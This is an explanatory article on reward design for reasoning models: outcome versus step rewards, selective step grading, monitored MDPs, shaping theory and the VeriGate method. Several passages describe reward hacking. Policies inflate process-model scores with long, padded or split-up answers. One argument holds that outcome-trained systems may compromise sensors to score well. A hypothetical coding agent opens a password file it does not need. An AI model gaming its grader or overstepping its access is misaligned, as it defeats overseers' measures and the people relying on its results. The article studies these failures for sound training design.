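# Hybrid reward schemes that supervise only chosen reasoning steps

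## Outcome rewards, step rewards and the reason to combine them selectively

Selective step supervision is a way of training AI models that reason in writing. A checker scores the final result of each attempt, and a grader scores only some of the steps that led to it. The idea grew out of two simpler schemes, rewarding only the result and rewarding every step.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to do next. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies this setup to school mathematics. The policy reads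 the problem and the lines written so far, then writes the next line. Each line is one step and counts as one action.

Outside tidy datasets, it is much less clear where a step begins and ends. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several approaches. Some systems score every token (a word or piece of a word), some merge neighbouring lines, and one divides the text according to the model's own confidence. Any scheme that grades only chosen steps also faces this problem, because it must first divide the reasoning into steps.

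An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. It is easy to compute when the result is easy to check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with a reward for correct answers and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

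A step reward goes to a single step of reasoning or a single action. People can assign it by hand, but reinforcement learning needs far more step rewards than people can supply, so developers usually train a process reward model (PRM) on labeled steps and use it to score the steps of new solutions. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from that step.

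### One problem, four answers

The algorithm behind much of this work is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer with the group. The result of the comparison is the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the training update:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

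In a problem that Uesato and colleagues used, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? One of their models worked out six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. It got the right answer, 12, through nonsensical reasoning. Suppose a policy produces this solution (B below) and three others.

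| Answer | First step | Second step | Advantage of both steps, outcome reward | Advantage of each step, step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 a day | two days, so 6 × 2 = 12 | +1 | +2, then +1 |
| B | 3 × 2 = 6 a day | "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | +1 | 0, then −1 |
| C | 3 × 2 = 6 a day | 6 × 3 = 18 | −1 | 0, then −1 |
| D | 3 + 2 = 5 a day | 5 × 2 = 10 | −1 | −2, then −1 |

With an outcome reward, the four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first two answers get an advantage of +1 and the last two get −1. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, so training reinforces the nonsense in B as strongly as the good reasoning in A. It also discourages C's sound first step as strongly as its faulty second one.

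Now suppose a PRM gives each step 1 if the reasoning is sound up to that point and 0 otherwise. Four of the eight grades are 1, so after the same normalization each grade becomes +1 or −1. *DeepSeekMath* then credits each step with the sum of the normalized grades from that step to the end. B's second step now gets −1, even though B's final answer is correct. A and B have identical first steps, but A's gets +2 and B's gets 0 because the sum includes the grades of later steps. Step rewards locate an error more precisely than outcome rewards do, but in this version an error also lowers the credit of the sound steps before it.

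### The two founding comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and step supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human raters found at least one wrong reasoning step.

The outcome-trained model learned from its own solutions, filtered by whether the answer was right. The process-trained model learned to imitate solutions that people had written out line by line. Their final-answer errors were nearly the same, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but trace error was 19.8% for the outcome-trained model and 11.4% for the process-trained one. When a reward model picked the best of 96 sampled solutions, final-answer error fell to 16.6% for the outcome-trained model and 14.8% for the process-trained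 one. Trace error fell to 12.4% and 4.4%, and the process-trained model's fell to 3.5% if the reward model had learned from step labels.

This is the origin of the common summary that step supervision buys better reasoning at about the same accuracy. The summary is roughly right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it suggests. The raters disagreed so often that the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both had to object to a step and 31.7% if one objection were enough, while the 11.4% would range from 4.8% to 18.0%. The process-trained model in the main comparison also received no step rewards, since it learned by imitation. When the team ran reinforcement learning against a PRM, trace error was 3.8%, but a reward model trained only on final answers did just as well, at 3.4%. That reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77%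 of the time, so it had apparently learned to check steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers. In other domains a bad step can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their satisfaction scores.

A recent result from medicine shows the same pattern. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) compares GRPO using outcome rewards alone with GRPO using both outcome and process rewards. In one configuration, adding process rewards barely changed outcome accuracy, from 0.777 to 0.782, but raised most of the process measures, several to about three times their outcome-only values or more.

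The second founding study, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), collected about 800,000 human step labels on solutions to MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and trained a PRM on them. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing among as many as 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat both a reward model trained on outcomes and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

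Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of an attempt caused the result. A failed solution to a hard problem shows only that there was a mistake somewhere, while a step label shows where it was. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) formalizes this with a model in which each further step makes good and bad earlier steps harder to tell apart. In that model, the number of attempts needed to judge a step from the final outcome grows exponentially with the number of steps after it.

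But the OpenAI team did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. The 78.2% score shows that a PRM is good at choosing between finished solutions, but not that a policy improves when it trains against the PRM's scores. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better at selecting answers, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better. R1-Zero, trained without step rewards, later scored 95.9% on a 500-problem MATH test, but it used a different and newer base model, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of step rewards. DeepSeek's researchers had tried PRMs and given them up. They found steps hard to define and judge, and reported that a learned grader invites reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well that its designers would not want.

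Effective as outcome rewards are, there are two reasons to grade steps as well. The first is the trace errors above, since a tutor or a doctor needs the reasoning to be right, too. The second is safety. The research organisation Ought, in *The spectrum* (2022), argued that capable systems trained on outcomes will eventually game whatever measures the outcome, by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is the easiest way to get a high score. Grading the process offers a way to penalise the method itself. Ought also expected most real systems to end up somewhere between grading only outcomes and grading only the process.

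### The ceiling argument

The main objection to grading every step is that it holds the policy down to what its graders already understand. Laid out in full, it goes like this:

1. Step rewards favour steps that the grader approves.
2. Graders approve what they can follow.
3. So training disfavours sound methods that the graders cannot follow.

The first premise is close to a description of how the advantage works. The second is a plausible claim about graders. Uesato and colleagues state that process-based training selects for steps humans understand. They give chip design as an example where this is a limitation, because anyone can measure a layout's area and power consumption, but grading each design decision takes detailed expertise. Lightman and colleagues' instructions told labelers to mark a step as negative if its computations were not easy to verify.

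Researchers with quite different aims accept that relying on human judgement of an agent's actions can limit its performance. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, in a passage that *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) reproduces, write that reliance on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the human underrates. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training agents on an overseer's approval of each action so that they will not learn harmful plans nobody understands. They accept that the agents will also miss excellent plans that nobody understands. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

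Go has an exact reward, though, because the rules determine who won. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward might be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that overseers do not understand could be a real discovery or could be exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and people cannot in general tell which.

"Ceiling" also overstates the conclusion when the scheme includes an outcome reward, because a sound but unfamiliar solution still earns the reward for its correct answer. The solution is at a disadvantage, and how large that is depends on how heavily the step grades count and whether a familiar route also reaches the answer.

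Debate between AI systems and other forms of assisted oversight aim to address the second premise by helping graders follow more of the reasoning. Selective step supervision addresses the first premise without changing the graders. It limits the step reward's influence to certain steps, so whether other steps are reinforced depends on the outcome and no longer on the grader's approval.

### The general form

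Most of these schemes fit one formula, at least approximately:

R = R_out + λ Σ g_t s_t

R is the total reward for an attempt and R_out is the outcome reward. The sum runs over the steps, s_t is the grade of step t, and λ (lambda) sets how much the step grades count relative to the outcome. The new term g_t is 1 if the scheme selects step t for grading and 0 otherwise. Setting every g_t to 0 gives plain outcome training, and setting every g_t to 1 gives an ordinary mixture of the two rewards.

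The choice of g_t can matter as much as the grades do. Go back to answer B, the one with two days in a day. Let its outcome reward be 1, let λ be 0.5, and let a sound step earn +1 and a faulty one −1. If the scheme grades both steps, the grades cancel and B earns 1, the same as if it graded neither. If it grades only the faulty second step, B earns 0.5. If it grades only the sound first step, B earns 1.5. The solution and the grader's opinions are identical in all four cases. (The formula gives only the total. Whether a grade then affects the whole answer or mainly its own step is a further design choice, as the table above showed.)

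Whatever sets g_t is the selection rule. The simplest rule ignores what the steps say and grades every k-th one. Emadi analyses that case, and finds even spacing the best protection against the worst case when every step loses information at the same rate. The rules of interest here respond to the attempt itself:

- An answer check can decide, as in *VeriGate* (2026), which uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers and turns to a PRM's step scores only when every answer is wrong.
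- The grader's confidence can decide, so that a step's grade counts or drops out according to how sure the grader is.
- A human labeler can abstain, giving no verdict on a step that he or she cannot judge.
- Relevance to safety can decide, with grades only for actions that could do harm and none for how the model goes about the rest of the task.
- A monitor can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action, and flag particular steps for a penalty.

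These selection rules differ considerably in how they treat an unfamiliar step, one the grader cannot readily judge as sound or faulty. A rule that exempts such steps from grading leaves room for methods the graders do not know, but it also exempts mistakes and deliberate tricks they do not recognise. Can a selection rule leave that room and still keep the oversight that step grading provides, or does it let unfamiliar reasoning go unreviewed?

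## What a step earns when nobody grades it

A selection rule leaves some steps ungraded, but the training algorithm still needs a number for the whole attempt, so the designer has to decide what an ungraded step contributes. In the general formula above, a step with g_t = 0 adds nothing to the sum, but the effect of this depends on the grading scale. If sound steps earn +1 and faulty ones −1, an ungraded step falls halfway between the two, whereas if sound steps earn 1 and faulty ones 0, it earns the same as a step graded faulty.

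Designers have roughly five options:

- Count the missing grade as zero.
- Leave the step out and average over the graded steps only.
- Give it a neutral value, such as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Predict the grade with a model trained on graded steps.
- Let the outcome decide, so that an ungraded step earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### A worked example

Take a scheme that weights the outcome and the steps equally:

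R = 0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × mean step score

Four solutions each have four steps and a correct answer. The first takes a familiar route and the labeler approves every step, so it earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The second has one fault that the labeler recognises, so its mean step score is 0.75 and it earns 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875. The rewards for the other two depend on how the scheme treats missing grades. The third takes a new route, with two approved steps and two that are sound but unfamiliar. The fourth has three approved steps and a fault on which the labeler abstains.

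| Treatment of a missing grade | New route, two unfamiliar steps | Faulty route, labeler abstains on the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Neutral value of 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| Leave out of the average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Let the outcome decide | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Predict, with a perfect predictor | 1.0 | 0.875 |

If missing grades count as zero, the new route earns 0.75, the same as if the labeler had rejected both unfamiliar steps, and less than the route with a known fault. Suppose GRPO compares these two routes with the familiar one in a single group. The familiar, faulty and new routes have rewards of 1.0, 0.875 and 0.75, which become advantages of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training then discourages the sound new solution as strongly as it encourages the familiar one, and neither encourages nor discourages the faulty one. If the group also includes a wrong answer with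 a reward of 0.25, the new route's advantage rises to about +0.1. The penalty is therefore greatest on problems that the policy already solves reliably.

Leaving out the unfamiliar steps restores the new route to 1.0, but it also raises the faulty route from 0.875 to 1.0 if the labeler abstains on the bad step.

No fixed value for ungraded steps can avoid both penalising sound reasoning and rewarding faults. Suppose an ungraded step earns v, between 0 and 1, and each step has a weight of 0.125 in the total reward. A sound step left ungraded then loses 0.125 × (1 − v) compared with approval, and a faulty one gains 0.125 × v compared with rejection. The loss and the gain always add up to 0.125, so reducing the penalty for unfamiliar reasoning increases the benefit of an unrecognised fault by the same amount. Avoiding this requires telling the two kinds of step apart, which takes a good prediction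 or another source of information.

Leaving ungraded steps out and letting the outcome decide their grades give the same figures in the table, but the two rules can give different rewards in other cases. If the answer is wrong and the solution has two approved and two ungraded steps, leaving the ungraded steps out gives 0.5, while letting the outcome decide gives 0.25. Leaving steps out also gives each remaining grade more weight. One rejection lowers the reward by 0.125 when the labeler grades all four steps and by 0.25 when the labeler grades only two. If nobody grades any step, the mean is zero divided by zero, so the scheme needs another rule for that case.

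### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

Reinforcement learning theory has a framework for missing rewards that builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action, and it assumes that the agent sees every reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its example is a household robot that gets good feedback for cleaning dishes and bad feedback for spilling water. If the owner is out, the robot gets no feedback, but the spill is just as undesirable.

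A monitored MDP adds a second process, the monitor, with states, actions and rewards of its own. At each step the environment generates a reward, and the monitor shows the agent either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". A truthful monitor shows the true reward or ⊥ and never a false number. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^t (environment reward + monitor reward)

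where γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and the monitor reward can be, for example, the cost of asking for feedback. The sum includes every environment reward, seen or unseen. This is why ⊥ differs from zero: a reward of zero is information about the action, while ⊥ is only information about the monitor.

Parisi and colleagues tried two shortcuts on a three-by-three grid. The agent earned 1 at the goal, lost 10 on penalty cells and paid 0.2 each time it asked to see its reward. An agent that read ⊥ as 0 learned to cross penalty cells without asking, and to ask only where the reward was positive. An agent that skipped learning whenever it saw ⊥ ended up asking for monitoring everywhere. In a variant where a button switched the monitor on and off, it moved at random while the monitor was off. (Leaving a step out of an average is milder than this, because the outcome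 reward still reaches the ungraded step.)

Assuming the best about unseen rewards causes a different problem. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent values both coins equally highly, so it takes the near one, doesn't see the reward and has no reason to revise its estimate. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, even though the reward is then unseen. But the agent can learn this policy only by pressing the button during training and accepting the penalty. Similarly, a scheme that gives full marks to every ungraded step will not reveal which steps deserved them unless someone grades some of those steps.

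If the agent can see each reward in at least some circumstances and can keep revisiting every state, and the monitor is truthful, then some algorithm converges to the optimal policy. If a reward is always hidden, the agent cannot distinguish between tasks that differ only in that reward, even if they call for opposite behaviour. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, take the best achievable policy to be the one that is optimal in the worst of these tasks, where every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but it can never observe what is on the left. After enough attempts it stops going left, even if the treasure is there.

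On a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest grade is 0, so this is a serious argument for the harshest row of the table. A designer who wants the best worst-case guarantee should treat a step that nobody can ever grade as a rejected one. With grades of +1 and −1, the cautious value would be −1, not 0. The drawback is that a reasoning model would lose any sound method that graders cannot assess.

This pessimism applies only to rewards that remain hidden after a proper search. An agent that became pessimistic too early would stop trying actions whose rewards it could have observed, so Kazemipour and colleagues add a separate component that keeps looking for observable rewards. The equivalent in step grading would be to seek a better-qualified labeler, or more time, before assigning a pessimistic reward to an unfamiliar step. The framework's guarantees assume a truthful monitor, which is a limitation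 here because labelers can be wrong.

### Predicting the missing grade

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested reward prediction with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot's reward is 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one. A neural network learns from the rewards the robot has seen and predicts the ones it hasn't. In a setting where the robot could ask to see its reward but asking carried a penalty, this method came close to the best possible return, and the robot soon stopped asking. Counting missing rewards as zero made the robot ask constantly, and skipping them made it ask whenever it watered.

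In another test, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. In principle the robot had no way to learn that plants on the right needed watering too, but it watered both halves about equally well. The network's error was almost the same on both sides.

Then the researchers put cacti in the unmonitored half. The robot loses 1 point each time it waters a cactus, but it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The network's squared error was now more than two billion times as large on unobserved rewards as on observed ones. The ratio is that large mostly because the error on observed rewards was almost zero, so nobody could have detected the failure by checking the network's accuracy on graded cases.

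A more cautious method trained 500 networks and optimised the policy for the most pessimistic predictions in small random samples of them. The researchers tested it in a garden with plants and cacti in both halves and unknown species only in the unmonitored half. With a single network, the robot watered one unknown species about four times per episode, more often than the ordinary plants in the monitored half. The numerical code for that species happened to be the exact opposite of the cactus code. The cautious policies watered that species about a fifth as often, and watered the ordinary plants slightly more than the single-network policy did.

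A PRM also predicts grades whenever it scores a kind of step that its labels did not cover. The prediction avoids the dilemma in the worked example if the new step resembles graded ones in the ways that matter, but it can be wrong with high confidence if the step does not. Moving the scores of uncertain steps back towards the lowest grade reduces the damage, but it also brings back some of the penalty on new methods.

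### When step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

Once the designer has chosen a value for missing grades, the next question is whether the step rewards only help the policy learn faster or also change which behaviour is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) answered this question for reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning.

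Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can keep collecting points by riding back and forth without ever reaching the goal. The same thing happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes. The researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it circled its starting point.

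The remedy is to charge 3 for each move back. More generally, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the discounted change in potential for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

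When the extra rewards are summed, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero once the attempt is over, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. The extra reward therefore shifts the total for every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in an appendix. For any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it. Such a reward may still be harmless in other tasks.

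In written reasoning, the state is the problem plus everything written so far. Suppose a PRM estimates the chance of success at 0.5 before the first step, then at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 after the first three steps, and a fourth step completes the solution. The designer uses these estimates as the potential but sets it to 0 once the solution is complete. With γ = 1, the four step rewards are +0.2, −0.3, +0.5 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. Any other complete solution to the problem also gets a total of −0.5. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) builds a PRM for robots that handle objects and derives the robot's extra rewards from it in this way, so the theorem applies.

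If the scheme rewards only the steps that raise the estimate, gains and losses no longer cancel. The same solution then receives +0.7, and a solution that dips and recovers several times receives more, as in the bicycle problem. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a similar example from a grid-navigation task. If only gains in potential count, an agent can collect up to about 2.0 in discounted reward by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells.

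Most step grades are not potential differences. When γ is 1 and the final potential is zero, potential-based rewards give every complete solution to a problem the same total. In the worked example, with missing grades counted as zero, the mean step scores are 1.0 for the familiar route, 0.75 for the route with the recognised fault and 0.5 for the new route. These grades favour some correct solutions over others, so they change which behaviour is optimal. All three routes would earn the same outcome reward, but the combined reward is highest for the familiar one.

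Designers often intend step rewards to change the optimal policy. In the face-mask problem, a designer who wants the policy to stop writing "2 days in a day" needs to rank a correct answer containing that phrase below one without it. A potential-based reward cannot do that, because it is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee is useful when step rewards are only a learning aid, but designers must give it up when the rewards express something they care about for its own sake. However, a selective scheme changes the optimal policy through both the grades and its treatment of missing grades, and usually only the grades reflect anyone's judgement.

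Researchers have looked for ways to add any extra reward without changing the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting such rewards into potential form in 2015, and that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this method can still alter the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero by the end of training instead. This restores the original optimum, but it also removes any incentive that only the step rewards provided. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential. A PRM that developers retrain as the policy improves does not meet that condition.

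### What outcomes can reveal about steps

Letting the outcome determine what ungraded steps earn has theoretical support. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares process data, which give the true reward of each step in a recorded attempt, with outcome data, which give only the sum. One total isn't enough to work out what each step earned, but the totals from many overlapping attempts can be, much as enough grocery bills reveal the price of each item.

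Their method splits the outcome data in two. On one half, it finds the step-reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half and hands the result to any algorithm that learns from process data. They prove that, with high probability, the filled-in rewards misjudge a policy's expected total by at most a constant times

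H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of attempts, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes a given action in a given state to how often the data contain that action in that state. The error shrinks with more data and grows only polynomially with the length of an attempt. For the same C, an attempt twice as long needs eight times as much data to keep the same bound. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms, since outcome data contain nearly as much information as process data.

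The result assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover whatever the learned policy might do. Surprisingly, the data only need to cover individual steps, not whole sequences. If a task has ten steps with two options each and someone collects data by choosing at random, any particular sequence turns up on average once in 1,024 attempts, but each single choice turns up in half of them, so C is only 2.

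This advantage largely disappears in written reasoning if the state includes all the earlier text. Two solutions that begin differently then never share a state again, so covering the last step means covering the whole solution. The comparison with process data still holds, because learning from process data also needs coverage, but the coverage assumption becomes far more demanding. The data don't cover methods that the policy has hardly ever tried.

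Later work identifies settings where outcome data do worse. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a fundamental separation between outcome and step feedback when the agent must explore as it learns. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a limit on learning from outcomes, using a task in which one of two actions is slightly better at every step. The learner sees only a single all-or-nothing result whose average equals the sum of the step rewards, so it must detect many small differences from one noisy signal. Emadi's exponential result describes a different situation, in which information about early steps fades over later ones, whereas an exact sum preserves it.

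Jia and colleagues also prove that a designer can use the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, as step rewards without losing the optimal policy. The shaping theorem helps explain why. The advantage of a step is its own reward plus the change in expected future reward, and that change is a potential difference, which does not alter the optimal policy.

But none of this helps when a step reward reflects something that the outcome omits. Suppose a coding agent can make a program pass its tests in two ways, one of which involves opening a file of passwords that it does not need. Both have an outcome of 1. The method of Jia and colleagues fits step rewards that add up to 1 in each case, so both get the same total. More data do not help, because the assumption that the outcome is the sum of everything that matters is false. In the terms of monitored MDPs, the penalty for opening the file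 is a negative reward that the outcome check never shows.

Whether the outcome reward is enough depends on what the step is for. There is a fairly good case for relying on it when an unfamiliar algebraic step serves only to reach the right answer, provided the policy tries such steps often enough. If an action does harm without changing the result, the outcome reward won't penalize the harm, so someone has to grade the action itself.

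### An experiment with fixed weights

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested mixtures very close to the one in the worked example. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion parameters, with GRPO on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The reward was

R = w × process reward + (1 − w) × outcome reward

where the process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution. A step that matches nothing earns 0, whether it is wrong or just different, so this is a working example of counting unfamiliar steps as zero. A further penalty applied to solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference.

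| Process weight w | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems | Share of 45 reasoning traces rated valid | Average deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.6 |

Accuracy rose with the process weight except at the bottom of the range, where a small process reward gave lower accuracy than none. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two reward signals conflicted. They may be right, but they trained each version only once, so differences between runs could also explain the dip. They call even the ten-point gap between process-only and outcome-only training indicative rather than confirmed.

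According to the paper's abstract, process-only training leads to more valid steps and more suitable lengths, but in the paper's own measurements it produced the fewest valid traces and the largest deviation in length. The model sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. Mixing in 10% outcome reward was associated with far better traces and slightly lower accuracy, though with only 45 problems and one run per version, this is a hint at most.

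The weight also determines how much reward a correct solution can lose by using an unfamiliar method. A correct four-step solution with two unfamiliar steps, each scored as zero, earns 0.75 at w = 0.5 and 0.55 at w = 0.9. A wrong four-step solution with three approved steps earns 0.375 at w = 0.5 and 0.675 at w = 0.9. Above w = 0.8, the familiar but wrong solution earns more than the correct one. The standard method nearly always works on grade-school problems, so the good accuracy at w = 0.9 is weak evidence about problems that need a new method.

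## Step rewards that depend on the answer check

The mixtures that Palandye and colleagues tested combine step grades and outcomes in the same proportion for every attempt. In several newer schemes, whether step grades are used depends on the answer check. VeriGate and VPPO use them only when answers are wrong, so that the model can learn from failed attempts. Posterior-GRPO and PAPO grade the reasoning only when the answer is right, to separate good reasoning from luck.

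### When every answer is wrong

GRPO compares the rewards of the answers in a group, so when they all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. If a policy solves a problem one time in twenty, this happens in about 66% of its groups of eight.

*VeriGate* reports that, before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. One epoch of GRPO (a single pass through the training problems) reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did little better, at 39.3% and 77.5% after the same training.

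VeriGate switches from ordinary GRPO to the PRM's step scores when every answer is wrong, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero. The advantages are also zero when every answer is right, but VeriGate doesn't switch in that case because the policy can already solve the problem.

In the all-wrong case, each step first receives a future-cumulated reward, which is its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps in the same solution:

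c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

Here r_j is the score of step j and S is the number of steps. The algorithm then subtracts the mean of all the c values in the group from each c value and divides the result by their standard deviation. Every token in a step gets the resulting advantage.

Take two wrong solutions with three steps each. X goes wrong at its third step and Y at its second.

| Step | PRM score | Future-cumulated reward | Advantage |
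|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.75 |
| X2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.40 |
| X3 (faulty) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.95 |
| Y1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.55 |
| Y2 (faulty) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.80 |
| Y3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.95 |

Ordinary GRPO would give all six steps zero credit. VeriGate encourages the sound steps and discourages the rest, and it gives X1 more credit than Y1 because X1 led to a better second step.

*DeepSeekMath* also sums the scores of later steps, but it normalizes them first, so a below-average step lowers the total. VeriGate sums the raw scores, so if these lie between 0 and 1, an extra step can't lower the total. For example, if the policy splits X2 into three shorter steps that each score 0.9, Y1's advantage falls from +0.55 to −0.21, even though Y is unchanged. VeriGate splits solutions at blank lines, so the policy has some control over how many steps it gets credit for.

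*VeriGate* proves that the advantages stay the same if all the future-cumulated rewards for a problem shift by the same amount or scale by the same factor. This rules out reward hacking through a writing style that raises all of them equally. The proof doesn't cover hacking by adding extra steps, which raises the rewards of early steps more than those of late ones.

### How much the gate contributes

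The VeriGate experiments trained 1.5B and 7B models on MATH with eight attempts per problem, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The headline gains over GRPO, about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model, are averages of relative improvements. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the 1.5B model and 1.6 for the 7B model. Much of the 12% comes from AIME, where the score rose from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem out of 30.

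The ablations (versions with one component removed) are more informative than the headline. These are the small model's results, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| The same product, used only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
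| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without the sum over later steps | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the crude product score to all-wrong groups raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, while VeriGate's more careful credit assignment added about one point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deciding when to use the PRM. VeriGate's lead over Dr. GRPO is also only about a point, which is small enough to treat with caution. In a further ablation, the researchers removed the gate and added a weighted outcome reward to every step score on every problem, but no weight gave a consistent improvement.

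The test for reward hacking used 2,969 MATH problems that the small model still failed completely after an epoch of GRPO. When the product of PRM scores was the only reward, that product rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed flat. High-scoring wrong answers tended to be long, with many steps and recurring stock words. With VeriGate, far fewer wrong answers got high scores.

The researchers then graded both policies' solutions with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which was not used in this training. The policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 on its own PRM and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14. This is decent evidence that VeriGate exploited its PRM less. But both policies solved under 2% of these problems, so the evidence for better reasoning rests on another PRM's scores. The hacking also did less damage than one might expect. After training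 on these problems alone, the two policies averaged 23.4% and 24.7% on the six benchmarks, compared with 14.9% for GRPO.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

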